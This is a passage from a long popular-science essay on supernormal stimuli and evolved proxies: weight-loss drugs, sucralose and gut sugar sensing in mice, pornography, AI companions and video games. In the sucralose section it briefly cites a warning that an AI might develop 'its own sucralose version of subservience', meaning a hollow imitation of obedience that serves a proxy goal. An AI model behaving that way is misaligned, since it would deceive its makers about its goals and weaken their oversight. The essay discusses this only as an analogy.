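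Newer weight-loss drugs act directly on appetite. Semaglutide, sold as Wegovy and Ozempic, imitates GLP-1, a hormone the gut releases after a meal that makes people feel full. In a 2021 trial of 1,961 adults, those who took it lost 14.9 per cent of their weight in 68 weeks, compared with 2.4 per cent on a placebo. In an earlier trial, John Blundell and colleagues gave semaglutide to 30 people with obesity, who then ate about 24 per cent less when they could eat freely. They also had fewer cravings and less liking for fatty, energy-dense food. The drug seems to reduce both hunger and the attraction of particular foods, so its success doesn't show which of the two matters more in overeating.

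Use of GLP-1 drugs has grown quickly. In November 2025 the health-policy organisation KFF reported that 18 per cent of American adults had taken one for any purpose, including diabetes, and 12 per cent were taking one at the time. Gallup's surveys found that 12.4 per cent had used one for weight loss in 2025, up from 5.8 per cent in early 2024. In the same surveys, which rely on self-reported height and weight, the share of adults who were obese fell from 39.9 per cent in 2022 to 37.0 per cent in 2025. Factors other than the drugs may have contributed to the fall.

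Participants who stopped taking semaglutide regained about two-thirds of the lost weight within a year. In a large American study of patient records, about 65 per cent of users without diabetes stopped taking the drugs within a year, often because of cost or side effects.

### The three questions

No single feature of processed food explains why people overeat it. Energy density and soft texture are the best-supported explanations, and both make fullness a less reliable guide to how much energy a person has eaten. The combination of fat and carbohydrate is the closest parallel to the giant egg, because it is exaggerated and people will pay more for it than for other foods they like equally. Sweetness is a weaker explanation than the candy bar example suggests, at least when it comes from sugar. Calorie-free sweeteners are a separate question.

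People who buy crisps know that they are processed, and most know that they are fattening, but this knowledge does not remove the extra appetite. In Hall's trial, people on the ultra-processed diet ate about 25 kilocalories less with each day that passed, but in the second week they were still eating 459 kilocalories more a day than on the unprocessed diet. Yet many people try to resist their appetite, and millions now take a drug to weaken it. The proxy reading predicts that the appetite will persist, and the local-exploitation reading predicts that people will try to resist it, so the food evidence supports each in part.

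*How much does processed food reduce survival or reproduction?* An invented example gives a sense of scale. Suppose 15 per cent of women who are not obese have no children, compared with 25 per cent of obese women, and mothers in both groups have 2.1 children on average. Obese women would then have about 12 per cent fewer children. If 40 per cent of women were obese, the average for all women would be about 5 per cent lower than if none were. *Early Life BMI Trajectories and Associations With Childbirth and Infertility Among Women* reports that the worldwide average fell from 4.8 children per woman in 1950 to 2.2 in 2021, a drop of more than half. Even if processed food caused all the obesity in the example, and obesity caused all the extra childlessness, food would account for only a small part of a decline that large.

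## Sucralose and sweetness without sugar

Sucralose, the sweetener in Splenda, activates the same receptors on the tongue as sugar but supplies almost no energy. This makes it a clearer everyday example of taste separated from nourishment than processed food, which still nourishes the people who overeat it.

It is therefore a favourite example in the debate on AI risk. Hanson's review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, quotes a warning by Yudkowsky and Soares that an AI might invent "its own sucralose version of subservience". Malmesbury (2024), in *There is way too much serendipity*, jokes that evolution gave people a simple mechanism for refuelling and they spend billions on fake fuel, "a classic case of the Human Alignment Problem". (Alignment, in that debate, means getting an agent to pursue the goals its makers intended.)

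*There is way too much serendipity* also helps explain why the tongue is so easy to fool. Small molecules without calories rarely activate human sweet receptors, and chemists discovered the five most widely used synthetic sweeteners by accidentally swallowing compounds they were working with. Before synthetic sweeteners, sweet food nearly always contained sugar, so, as with Staddon's giant eggs, there was little selection for a more discriminating tongue.

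Animals have a second way of detecting sugar, however, and it works after they have swallowed it.

### Mice that cannot taste sweetness

De Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008), in *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling*, studied mice without the gene *Trpm5*, which taste cells need to signal sweetness. They offered these mice and normal mice a choice between plain water and sugar water. Even the mice without the gene preferred the sugar water within about ten minutes, according to Scientific American's *Sensing Sweets Without Taste*. When the team repeated the test with sucralose, normal mice preferred it to water, but the mice without the gene never did. The mice without the gene must have been responding to something that sugar does in the body and sucralose does not.

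Dopamine measurements showed the same pattern. Science News' *Calorie Kick* reports that both sugar and sucralose raised dopamine in normal mice, but only sugar raised it in mice that could not taste.

Taste still contributes a good deal. The review *Mechanisms and Functions of Sweet Reception in Oral and Extraoral Organs* reports that mice without sweet receptors prefer sugar less strongly than normal mice do. In *Ablation of TRPM5 in Mice Results in Reduced Body Weight Gain*, normal female mice on a high-fat diet ate 16 kilocalories a day, or 18 when they could also eat a chocolate ball rich in fat and sugar. Mice without *Trpm5* ate 13 kilocalories either way. When they had the chocolate, they got 3 kilocalories from it, compared with 9 for normal mice. The mice without *Trpm5* also detect other tastes poorly, so the difference may not be due to sweetness alone.

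### From the gut to the brain

Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020), in *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference*, traced the signal that sugar triggers after it is swallowed. They gave mice one bottle of glucose solution and one of acesulfame K, another calorie-free sweetener, at concentrations the mice found equally attractive. At first the mice drank from both at similar rates, but within 48 hours they were drinking almost entirely the glucose. Mice that could not taste sweetness made the same switch.

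Glucose activated a group of neurons in the brainstem, even when the team put it straight into the gut. The sweetener did not activate them. The signal travelled along the vagus nerve, which connects the gut and the brain, and when the team cut the nerve, the brainstem stopped responding.

Tan and colleagues then used a toxin to stop the sugar-activated neurons from passing on their signals. The treated mice kept their innate attraction to sweetness and still preferred either sweet solution to water, but they never learned to prefer glucose to the sweetener.

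The team also created a preference for a less sweet drink. They offered mice two artificially sweetened drinks, one grape and one cherry, and made one much sweeter than the other. The mice drank only 18 per cent of their total from the less sweet bottle. The team then added to that bottle a drug that switched on the brainstem neurons, and after 48 hours its share had risen to 61 per cent. In mice whose neurons did not respond to the drug, the share stayed at about 20 per cent.

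De Araujo and colleagues had concluded that their mice chose sugar for its calories. Tan and colleagues found instead that the gut detects glucose through SGLT1, a protein that carries glucose into the cells lining the gut. SGLT1 also carries MDG, a molecule built like glucose that the body cannot use for energy, but not fructose, which the body can use.

| Substance | Triggers the gut's glucose sensor | Supplies energy | Mice learn to prefer it |
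|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MDG | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fructose | No | Yes | No |
| Acesulfame K | No | No | No |

The mice's learned preference depends on whether the sugar triggers the sensor, not on how much energy it provides. This rarely matters in ordinary food, because table sugar is half glucose and half fructose, and the glucose is enough to trigger the sensor.

Fat has a similar pathway. Li, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference*, found that fat in the gut makes mice prefer fat even when they cannot taste it. A snack that combines fat and carbohydrate may therefore produce two such signals, which might help explain why people bid more for the combination.

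### The cells that tell sugar from sweetener

*The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell* (Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2022) tested sucralose itself and identified cells that distinguish it from sugar. These neuropod cells sit in the lining of the upper small intestine and connect directly to the vagus nerve. The team bred mice whose neuropod cells shut down under green light and threaded an optical fibre into each animal's gut. The usual rigid fibres pierced the intestine, so the team had to design a flexible one.

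All the mice had already learned to prefer sugar to sucralose. In a one-hour test, green light silenced the light-sensitive cells that some of the mice had. Those mice took 59 per cent of their drink from the sugar bottle, close to the 50 per cent that would mean indifference, while their littermates without such cells took 91 per cent under the same light. Silencing the cells did not change how much the mice drank in total, and their preference for sugar returned when the light was off.

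Neuropod cells also respond to sucralose, but the chemical messenger they release is ATP rather than the glutamate they release for sugar. When Buchanan and colleagues blocked glutamate receptors in the gut, the share of their intake that mice drank from the sugar bottle fell from 82 to 44 per cent. When they used light to excite the neuropod cells of mice drinking sucralose, the mice drank more of it.

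These experiments used small groups, with only four mice in the test that blocked glutamate. Researchers also disagree about how the glucose signal reaches the brain. The review *Learning of food preferences* cites several studies in which animals still learned to prefer flavours paired with glucose after researchers cut the vagus nerve below the diaphragm. But Yamada, Natsubori and colleagues (2025), in *Immediate glucose signaling transmitted via the vagus nerve in gut–brain neural communication*, found that glucose in the gut activates the frontal cortex through the vagus nerve. The signal may well have more than one route. Neither set of results challenges the finding that animals learn preferences from glucose after they swallow it.

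On this evidence, sucralose is not a supernormal stimulus for mice, because they end up preferring sugar. *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* describes an experiment in which mice chose sucralose over sugar only when researchers stimulated their dopamine neurons as they drank it. Tinbergen's red rod, by contrast, outperformed the parent's bill without any such intervention.

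### Hunger and weight in people

The evidence that people have the same pathway is still thin. Charles Zuker, whose lab Tan worked in, thinks humans have essentially the same one, according to HHMI, the medical institute that funds him. Buchanan and colleagues grew gut tissue from one human donor and found that it released glutamate in response to sugar but not to sucralose. The review *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* cautions that the animal findings do not show that the same mechanisms determine what children choose to eat.

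FoundMyFitness' *Sucralose Stimulates Hunger More Than Sugar*, an article on a health website, describes a trial in which 75 adults aged 18 to 35 drank either water, a drink with 75 grams of sugar, or an equally sweet sucralose drink on each of three visits. They were hungrier after sucralose than after sugar. Sucralose also altered activity in a part of the brain that regulates appetite, and the effects differed with body weight.

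A sucralose drink can leave people hungrier than a sugar drink does without stimulating hunger itself, because 75 grams of sugar contain about 300 kilocalories, which should make people less hungry. Experiments on mice suggest that sucralose may even restrain appetite briefly. In *Sequential appetite suppression by oral and visceral feedback to the brainstem*, certain neurons that suppress appetite responded strongly while mice licked sucralose, but not when researchers infused it into the stomach.

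Hunger after one drink is also a poor guide to changes in weight. Someone who replaces the sugary drink with the sucralose one takes in fewer calories overall unless they eat 300 extra kilocalories later. If they make the swap every day, the calorie reduction shrinks as they lose weight, because Polidori, Hall and their colleagues estimate that appetite rises by roughly 100 kilocalories a day for each kilogram lost. If they ate enough to satisfy this extra appetite, they would stop losing weight after about 3 kg. That is a rough upper limit for someone who used to drink the equivalent of two cans of cola a day, and most people would have less sugar to replace.

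More broadly, Tan and colleagues write that sweeteners have done almost nothing to reduce sugar consumption or craving in more than four decades of use in consumer products. They suggest that this is because sweeteners never activate the gut pathway. That is plausible, but sugar's low price and presence in so many foods may also play a part. National totals also don't show how much sugar people who use sweeteners would otherwise have eaten.

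### A chain of proxies

If Anyone Builds It traces the human liking for sugar to genes that linked its taste to reward. The mouse experiments show that selection also linked reward to the arrival of glucose in the gut. The mice learn to associate this second reward with the flavour that came before it, so after two days a flavour's appeal partly reflects what the drink contained.

The second signal is still a proxy. Sweetness used to go with sugar, glucose in the gut goes with usable energy, energy goes with better health when food is scarce, and better health goes with more surviving children. The mice's learned preference depends on the signal from glucose in the gut, which MDG also triggers without supplying any energy. No sensor could detect a meal's effect on the number of someone's descendants when the meal is eaten, because that effect appears years later, if it is detectable at all.

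This gives the local-exploitation reading some support, since sweetness without sugar loses most of its appeal once the gut has had time to respond. Cannell's picture of drives that back one another up seems to apply even within a single appetite. But the correction always pushes the animal towards sugar. That suits a wild mouse, which may soon be short of energy. In a person who already eats too much, the same mechanism would strengthen the preference for sugar, the more harmful of the two choices. Backup systems guard against the problems that ancestors faced, which rarely included a lasting surplus of sugar.

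Most people who choose sucralose do so to avoid calories, so their choice is partly a defence against sugary food. They know that its sweetness is a false cue for calories and buy it for that reason, whereas in other cases knowing that a cue is false is a reason to resist it.

Choosing a diet cola may be evidence for both readings, because what the choice shows depends on the alternative. If someone picks it over an ordinary cola, their concern about weight or health has outweighed their desire for sugar, as the local-exploitation reading would expect. If they pick it over water, they want sweetness for its own sake, as the proxy reading claims. Even the wish to be slim need not come from an interest in descendants, since people also diet to look good or feel well, and those are proxies too.

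Sucralose probably does little harm to survival or reproduction. A forager who filled up on it in a lean season might starve, but a person with calories to spare loses nothing by missing 300 kilocalories and may be slightly healthier. That would change only if sucralose harmed health in some other way or led people to eat back more calories than they had saved.

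## Pornography and simulated partners

Pornography imitates the sight of a willing partner and lets viewers reach orgasm with no chance of conception. In *What Jewel Beetles Can Teach Us About Porn, Men, and Marriage*, the Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank that promotes marriage, compares male viewers with the beetles that mount beer bottles.

That comparison combines three claims: that pornography arouses people more than a partner does, that it is addictive, and that it replaces sex with partners. Each could be true without the others. A man might find films less exciting than his wife and still feel unable to stop watching them, or he might much prefer a partner and watch films because he hasn't found one.

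### How the body responds to an image

Viewers become aroused by films of people they will never meet, but they habituate to the same material, as gull chicks did to the red patch. *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (Ley, Prause and Finn, 2014) cites several experiments that found this habituation, including one in which people got used to sexual images faster than to unpleasant ones.

In many animals, a new female revives a male's sexual interest, which biologists call the Coolidge effect. According to *Female novelty and male status dynamically modulate ejaculate expenditure*, male red junglefowl, the wild relatives of chickens, release fewer and fewer sperm as they keep mating with the same hen, and somewhat more when they first mate with a new one.

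In 2015, Joseph and colleagues reported a similar effect in men. Twenty-one men watched films of the same woman in several sessions and then a film of a different woman. While watching the new woman, they ejaculated sooner, and their semen contained more motile sperm (sperm that can swim). The sample was small, and the result needs repeating.

Brain recordings and ratings provide further evidence that men respond to novelty. *Electrophysiological Evidence of Enhanced Processing of Novel Pornographic Images* (Wang, Chen and Zhang, 2022) compared 27 people prone to problems with pornography and 25 who were not. Both groups responded more strongly to new sexual images than to a familiar one. *The Great Porn Experiment V2.0* (Sculley and Watkins, 2022) tested a popular claim that internet pornography exploits men's taste for new women. Sculley and Watkins found that sexual arousal made familiar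 women less salient when men judged attractiveness, but the men were rating pictures and may feel differently about someone they love.

Signs of rivals may also affect a male's semen. When a female mates with several males, their sperm compete to fertilise her eggs, so a male gains by producing more sperm when rivals are present. In *Sperm competition risk drives plasticity in seminal fluid composition*, male mice exposed to cues of three other males had about 20 per cent more stored sperm than mice exposed to cues of one. The number of females they encountered made no difference. In 2005, Kilgallon and Simmons showed 52 men explicit pictures of either two men with a woman or three women. Those who saw the pictures with men in them produced semen with a higher percentage of motile sperm. But in a 2018 experiment, men who imagined a partner's infidelity did not produce better semen, so the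 effect of rivals in humans remains doubtful.

The best-replicated result is that more or longer sexual stimulation tends to improve a semen sample. *Longer Arousal, Better Semen* (2025) found that infertile men produced better samples when they viewed erotic material for longer. It also describes earlier work by Yamamoto and colleagues in which men produced better samples with erotic images than without them.

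More immersive erotica does not always increase the number of motile sperm in a sample. Rosenkjær, Pacey and colleagues (2022) collected 504 semen samples from 63 Danish donors for *Effects of virtual reality erotica on ejaculate quality of sperm donors*. The donors rolled dice to decide whether to watch on a screen or through a virtual reality headset. Fourteen hours after a previous ejaculation, samples produced with the headset had about 90 million motile sperm, compared with 57 million for the screen. After the average wait of 58 hours there was no difference, and after the longest waits the screen samples had more.

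### Is the image stronger than a partner?

In *Pornography addiction* (2013), the neurosurgeon Donald Hilton argues that pornography is a supernormal stimulus. He relies on experiments by Tinbergen and the biologist Dietrich Magnus in which male butterflies preferred artificial females to real ones. In his view, surgically enlarged breasts, "presented in limitless novelty", have the same effect on men. As evidence that men now prefer images to real women, he quotes the writer Naomi Wolf, who claimed that real naked women had become "just bad porn".

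A quotation cannot replace an experiment like the one on butterflies. Researchers would have to offer people a choice between a film and a willing partner, and nobody has done this properly. The nearest evidence suggests that the partner is the stronger stimulus, if semen quality measures men's response as pecks measured that of gull chicks. Rosenkjær and colleagues cite studies in which men produced better semen during intercourse than by masturbation, perhaps because intercourse was more arousing or lasted longer.

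Pornography clearly exaggerates novelty, since a viewer can see more new naked bodies in an hour than most people see in person in a lifetime. It may be supernormal in this respect while falling short of a partner in touch, smell and affection. It is also immediate and nearly free, and people may choose it for those reasons even if they would find a partner more exciting.

### The dispute over addiction

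Hilton's case for pornography addiction rests mainly on a protein called DeltaFosB, which switches genes on and off in the nucleus accumbens. Researchers found that the protein builds up there in animals that are addicted to drugs or that eat or mate to excess. When they made animals produce more of it, the animals ate, ran or mated more; when they suppressed it, sexual performance declined. Hilton concludes that addiction is a harmful form of learning that sex, like cocaine, can produce.

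He also points to an inconsistency in psychiatry. Two people may spend hours every night at a computer until their work and relationships suffer, one playing poker and the other searching for pornography. Under DSM-5, the American psychiatric manual of 2013, only the gambler can be diagnosed with an addiction. Some critics demand experiments that expose children to pornography, and he replies that nobody ran such an experiment with tobacco either.

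The protein's role in animals does not show that pornography has the same effect on people, and Hilton concedes that research on sexual addiction lags behind research on gambling and food. In *Neuroscience research fails to support claims* (2011), Reid, Carpenter and Fong had already criticised an earlier paper of his. They objected to treating brain shrinkage on scans as a sign of addiction, since brains also shrink with normal ageing.

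In a common account of addiction, people first take a drug because they like it and later because they crave it, even as the pleasure fades. Ley and colleagues found no study that showed this shift in people who watch pornography. A stronger brain response to sexual images doesn't show it, because football fans also respond more strongly to pictures of their own team. They think that many people who call themselves addicted have a strong sex drive or a moral objection to what they watch. In a study of young adults in New Zealand, 0.8 per cent of men said that their sexual behaviour was out of control and interfered with daily life. Ley and colleagues multiplied this figure by the share of treatment-seekers who report problems with pornography (82 per cent) and the share whose problem clinicians confirm (88 per cent) to estimate that about 0.6 per cent of men in the United States have such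 a problem.

A small brain-scanning study published later that year, *Neural Correlates of Sexual Cue Reactivity* (2014), gives some support to the shift from liking to craving. Voon and colleagues reported that men with compulsive sexual behaviour wanted explicit material more than other men did, but did not like it more. This weakens Ley and colleagues' objection, but the team scanned the men only once, so the difference may have existed before the men ever watched pornography. *Online Porn Addiction*, a systematic review sympathetic to the idea of addiction, acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from small, cross-sectional studies of heterosexual men. Another review, *Should problematic pornography use be considered an addiction?* (2018), found that withdrawal and tolerance, two standard signs of drug addiction, are hard to demonstrate.

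Official diagnoses reflect this uncertainty. *Aggravation of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Due to Excessive Porn Consumption* notes that the World Health Organization's current classification lists compulsive sexual behaviour as a disorder of impulse control, not an addiction, while the 2022 revision of the American diagnostic manual recognises it as neither. A small minority of viewers plainly have a serious problem, however it is classified, but the behaviour of ordinary viewers matters more for the number of births in a population.

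### Are young adults having less sex?

More young adults in the United States are going without sex. Ueda and colleagues (2020), in *Trends in Frequency of Sexual Activity and Number of Sexual Partners*, used a national survey to estimate how many adults had no sex in the past year. Between 2000–2002 and 2016–2018, the share rose from 18.9 to 30.9 per cent among men aged 18 to 24, from 7.0 to 14.1 per cent among men aged 25 to 34, and from 7.0 to 12.6 per cent among women aged 25 to 34. In the same survey in 2024, about 24 per cent of all adults under 30 reported no sex in the past year, twice the share in 2010.

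Ueda and colleagues described the trend but did not test whether pornography caused it. Sexual inactivity rose mainly among unmarried men, and men with low incomes or without full-time work were more likely to be inactive. Among women aged 25 to 34, inactivity rose nearly as much as among men of that age, although women generally watch much less pornography. Later marriage, worse job prospects and video games are other possible causes.

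Other countries show different patterns. According to *Changes in, and factors associated with, frequency of sex in Britain*, the share of men aged 16 to 44 who had had no sex in the past month rose from 26 per cent around 2000 to 29 per cent around 2011, as broadband spread. It stayed at 47 per cent among single men but rose from 9 to 13 per cent among men who were married or living with a partner. In Japan, the share of men aged 18 to 39 with no experience of heterosexual intercourse rose from 20.0 per cent in 1992 to 25.8 per cent in 2015, according to Ghaznavi, Sakamoto and colleagues (2019) in *Trends in heterosexual inexperience among young adults in Japan*. Fast internet connections were not yet common for much of that period.

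It is also unclear how much pornography viewing has grown. Ley and colleagues report that the share of Americans who watch sexual films in a given year has stayed near 22 per cent since 1973, which makes it hard to attribute a new trend to pornography. But this share doesn't measure how much each person watches, which may have increased a great deal.

### Pornography and marriage

People without partners may watch more pornography because they are alone, so simply comparing viewers with non-viewers cannot show which causes which. Malcolm and Naufal (2014) tried to solve this problem in *Are Pornography and Marriage Substitutes for Young Men?*, which studied 1,512 American men aged 18 to 35, surveyed between 2000 and 2004. Men who said they had looked at a pornographic website in the past month were about 7 percentage points less likely to be married than similar men who had not.

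To test whether pornography affects marriage, Malcolm and Naufal used an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects marriage only by changing how much pornography men watch. They chose how urban a man's area was, because cities had faster internet connections. But city-dwellers also differ in jobs, social life and the age at which they marry, and Malcolm and Naufal admit that their case for the instrument is weak on this point.

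The instrument also has little effect on viewing. By a common rule of thumb, an instrument is too weak to trust if its F statistic, a measure of strength, is below 10. Malcolm and Naufal report 12.1, but that figure appears to describe their whole equation for predicting viewing, including age and churchgoing. Their published figures for urbanisation alone imply an F of about 3. One of their estimates, read literally, implies that pornography lowers a man's chance of being married by 532 percentage points, which is impossible. They caution that such figures apply only to tiny changes in viewing, but a weak instrument can also produce estimates this extreme.

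Malcolm and Naufal's comparison with other websites raises a further doubt. In the model they prefer for this comparison, the estimated effect on marriage was −0.63 for pornography, −0.59 for financial and news sites and −0.57 for health sites. It seems unlikely that reading financial news could substitute for marriage almost as well as pornography does. More probably, men who used the web in the early 2000s differed from other men in ways that the model missed. Use of religious websites was associated with more marriage, which Malcolm and Naufal take as support for their conclusion, but religious men are more inclined to marry anyway.

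Only 7 per cent of the men said they viewed pornography online, although Malcolm and Naufal cite research in which 87 per cent of young men used pornography of some kind. Many of the men counted as non-viewers probably did view it.

Following the same people over time deals better with reverse causation. Goins-Phillips (2018), in *New Study Reveals Link Between Marriage and Young Men*, describes research by the sociologists Samuel Perry and Kyle Longest, who used a survey that tracked young Americans into adulthood. Men who watched a lot of pornography were less likely to marry later, but women who did were not. The viewing came before the marriage, so marriage cannot have caused it. But shyness and poor prospects might still lead a man both to watch more at 20 and to be single at 28.

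### What happened when broadband arrived

Broadband reached some places earlier than others for reasons that had little to do with who lived there, so economists can compare those places without relying on people's reports of what they watched. This reduces the problem of reverse causation, but pornography's effect is hard to isolate because broadband also brought dating sites, jobs and entertainment.

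In IZA's *Search and mating*, the economist Andriana Bellou estimates that broadband made marriage rates among Americans in their twenties roughly 13 to 30 per cent higher than they would otherwise have been, probably because people met partners online. If pornography discouraged marriage in the same period, other effects of the internet outweighed that effect.

Guldi and Herbst (2015), in *Offline Effects of Online Connecting*, compared American counties between 1999 and 2007. They estimate that broadband explains at least 13 per cent of the fall in births to teenagers. They suggest that teenagers found information about contraception, spent less time together in person or saw better job prospects. They estimated that teenagers had less sex and used more contraception, but neither result was statistically significant, and they did not propose pornography as a cause. A girl who avoids a birth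 at 17 may still have as many children by 40 as she would have had otherwise.

In *Does broadband Internet affect fertility in Germany?*, Billari, Giuntella and Stella studied broadband's effect on births using differences in whether households could get a fast connection. They estimate that broadband raised the probability of a birth by about 13 percentage points among highly educated women aged 25 to 45, and they found no significant effect on men or less educated women. Broadband also made the highly educated women much more likely to work from home, which Billari and colleagues think helped them combine a job with children.

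These are the closest studies available, but they measure how an internet connection affects births. No published study seems to have measured whether pornography itself changes how many children people have.

### AI companions

Unlike a film, a chatbot can reply to its users, remember their day and flirt with them. In a survey of about 3,000 American adults published in 2025 by the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University, 19 per cent had chatted with an AI system designed to act as a romantic partner, including 31 per cent of young men and 23 per cent of young women. Common Sense Media, a charity concerned with children's use of technology, surveyed 1,060 American teenagers in spring 2025 and found that 72 per cent had used an AI companion, a category that included friends and fictional characters, and 52 per cent did so at least a few times a month. Having used a companion does not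 mean having a relationship with one, and 80 per cent of the teenage users spent more time with real friends than with AI companions.

Studies of chatbots and loneliness raise the same question of reverse causation as studies of pornography, but researchers can assign people to use a chatbot. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness in the short term about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. In a four-week trial, the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI assigned 981 people to different kinds of conversation with ChatGPT. Those who used it most ended up lonelier and socialised less, but participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot.

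Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano asked 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to a companion chatbot or, as a comparison group, playing word games. They found that the chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. But ten minutes a day with a chatbot chosen by researchers is mild exposure compared with months devoted to a partner the user designed. None of these trials lasted long enough to show whether users stop dating, and none measured births.

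### What viewers know and what they may lose

Pornography imitates two cues, naked bodies and signs of sexual willingness, and exaggerates a third, novelty. An AI companion imitates attention and affection, and may exaggerate them by never being tired or busy.

Viewers of pornography are aroused even though they know a screen is not a partner, whereas a male beetle may be unable to tell a bottle from a female. The viewers' arousal is therefore much better evidence about what people want than the gull's attempt to hatch a wooden egg. Malcolm and Naufal note that in research where 87 per cent of young men used pornography, only 67 per cent found it acceptable, so at least a fifth of the men used it against their own judgement. This supports the proxy reading for sexual pleasure, but it does not show that viewers have stopped wanting partners. The Institute for Family Studies cites a review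 that linked pornography to having more sexual partners, though none of the studies in it looked at internet pornography.

Pornography seems to do little direct biological harm. In a study of Chinese men, *Pornography Use Could Lead to Addiction*, those who masturbated more often while watching it had a lower sperm concentration, probably in part because they had ejaculated more recently. They also had a higher share of normally shaped sperm.

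A larger loss would have to come from people who never form a couple. Suppose, as an invented example, that 80 per cent of non-viewers eventually marry and 73 per cent of viewers do. This gap assumes that the whole of Malcolm and Naufal's simplest estimate is an effect of pornography and that it lasts for life. If married men had two children on average and unmarried men one, viewers would have 1.73 children each and non-viewers 1.80, a difference of about 4 per cent. Unlike beetles, people mostly pair off, so a man who withdraws from dating may also leave a woman without a partner, and both could have fewer children.

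## Video games and phones

In *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization*, Yudkowsky wrote that at least three people had died after playing online games for days without rest, and that others had lost spouses, jobs and children to World of Warcraft. He predicted that the competition he blamed for the candy bar would also make games more and more engaging, until the heaviest players dropped out of the gene pool. He guessed that a game only 5 per cent more addictive than a rival might win half of the rival's customers. Makers gain nothing from players who can no longer pay, which might limit how addictive games become, but he doubted that competing firms would stop there.

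### Deaths, disorder and hours

Some people have died after playing video games for days. In August 2005 a 28-year-old South Korean, Lee Seung Seop, collapsed in an internet café after playing the strategy game StarCraft for about fifty hours with little food or sleep. Police blamed heart failure brought on by exhaustion. In January 2015 a 32-year-old man died in a Taiwanese café after three days of play. Newspapers and medical journals have recorded perhaps a few dozen such deaths. Even if nine in ten went unrecorded, the total would be a few hundred among more than a billion players, far too few to change the gene pool.

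The forecast is more plausible for players who survive but neglect everything else. The World Health Organization's current classification of diseases, in force since 2022, includes gaming disorder. People have it if they cannot control their play, put it ahead of other interests and carry on despite harm, normally for at least a year. In 2021 Matthew Stevens and colleagues pooled 53 studies from 17 countries and estimated that about 3 per cent of people had the disorder, or about 2 per cent counting only the studies with better samples. In 2017 Andrew Przybylski and colleagues applied criteria proposed by American psychiatrists and estimated 0.3 to 1.0 per cent. Questionnaires differ too much between studies to show whether the disorder has become more common since 2007.

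American teenagers' time diaries show that their computer leisure rose from 22 minutes a day in 2003 to 96 minutes in 2019, according to *The Collapse of Teen Fertility in the Digital Era* (Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, 2026), though these figures don't separate games from other uses. But World of Warcraft subscriptions fell from about 12 million in 2010 to 5.5 million in 2015, when the game's maker stopped publishing the number.

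One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that a game might lose customers by being too addictive. He had never bought World of Warcraft because he found certain games harder to resist than most people do. If enough people at risk do the same, the most addictive games lose sales. But many of the subscribers who left may have moved to newer games, as one would also expect from Yudkowsky's account.

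Changes in how firms charge have strengthened his argument. A firm that charges a monthly subscription earns the same whether a subscriber plays for ten hours a week or sixty. Many later games are free to start and make their money from purchases during play, and many phone apps sell their users' attention to advertisers. In both cases, extra time is worth more to the firm than under a subscription.

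### What keeps people playing

Yudkowsky said he didn't know all the tricks used in video games, but he guessed at four: challenges balanced between easy and impossible, unpredictable rewards, an ever-increasing score and the company of other players. Research since then supports most of his list, though few experiments isolate one feature at a time.

*Graded challenge.* A task that is slightly too hard for comfort can absorb people completely, a state the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi called flow. Most activities become too easy as people improve, but a game can keep adjusting its difficulty. In 2017 researchers at the games company Electronic Arts reported a trial in which a phone puzzle game set the difficulty at the level most likely to keep each player going. Engagement rose by up to 9 per cent.

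B. F. Skinner and other psychologists found that pigeons and rats work steadily for rewards that arrive unpredictably, and persist for a long time after the rewards stop. Part of the reason is that a run of failures is weak evidence that the rewards have stopped. If a lever normally gives a reward every time, an animal can tell after one or two failures that it has stopped. If it gives a reward one time in ten at random, twenty presses in a row will all fail about 12 per cent of the time even when the lever still works. Games use the same variable reward schedule when a defeated monster occasionally drops a rare item. The experiments are strong evidence about how animals respond to levers, but weaker evidence about how much longer people play because of random rewards.

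*Visible progress and rank.* Ashton Anderson and Etan Green (2018) examined 133 million chess games and found that players worked to beat their own best rating and tended to quit once they had. A score can therefore lead players to stop as well as keep them playing. A game maker who wants longer sessions has to set a new target immediately, as many games do with levels, daily tasks and seasonal rankings.

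Online games offer the company of real teammates, who may be annoyed when a player leaves early. Simulated company can also attract players. Another reader of the essay recalled that as a child he preferred the single-player game Mega Man 64 to going outside because its recorded dialogue felt like company.

Games are not supernormal stimuli in the strict sense, because they have no single natural counterpart. Tinbergen could compare a red rod with the parent's bill, or an enlarged egg with a normal one. Foragers also faced graded challenges, uncertain returns and rivalry for rank, but games combine these, remove the waiting and supply them at any hour. The combination resembles Tinbergen's finding that the effects of separate features add up. Games also partly separate reward from benefit. The player gets the feeling of a successful hunt without any meat, but a high rank is a real rank among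 the people who play, and friends made in a game can be real friends.

### Games and young men's work

If games displace other parts of life, some of the loss should show up in paid work. In *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*, Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2021) studied American men aged 21 to 30, whose working hours had fallen more since 2004 than those of older men or of women. They used diaries in which people account for one 24-hour day, and left out members of the armed forces and full-time students aged 24 and under.

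They first estimated how men usually divide extra leisure. They found that gaming and recreational computing are a "leisure luxury" for young men, meaning that their share of leisure grows as free time grows. As an invented example, if men with 1 per cent more leisure typically spend 2 per cent more time on games, a 5 per cent rise in leisure should raise gaming by about 10 per cent. If gaming rises by 50 per cent instead, the model attributes the other 40 points to better games. Better games make an hour off work more valuable, and the model estimates how many hours of work men give up as a result.

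In the 2017 working-paper version, Aguiar and colleagues calculated that improvements in games and computing since 2004 would be expected to reduce young men's paid hours by 1.5 to 3.0 per cent. That was 38 to 79 per cent of the difference between the decline in their hours and the decline in older men's. They attributed about half of young men's additional leisure to the same improvements. For someone who works 2,000 hours a year, the reduction is 30 to 60 hours, or roughly an hour a week at most.

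This method's weakness is that "better games" means whatever the usual pattern leaves unexplained. Cheaper consoles or more friends online would count as better games. So would a lack of money, if men without wages gave up bars and travel for gaming because it costs little per hour.

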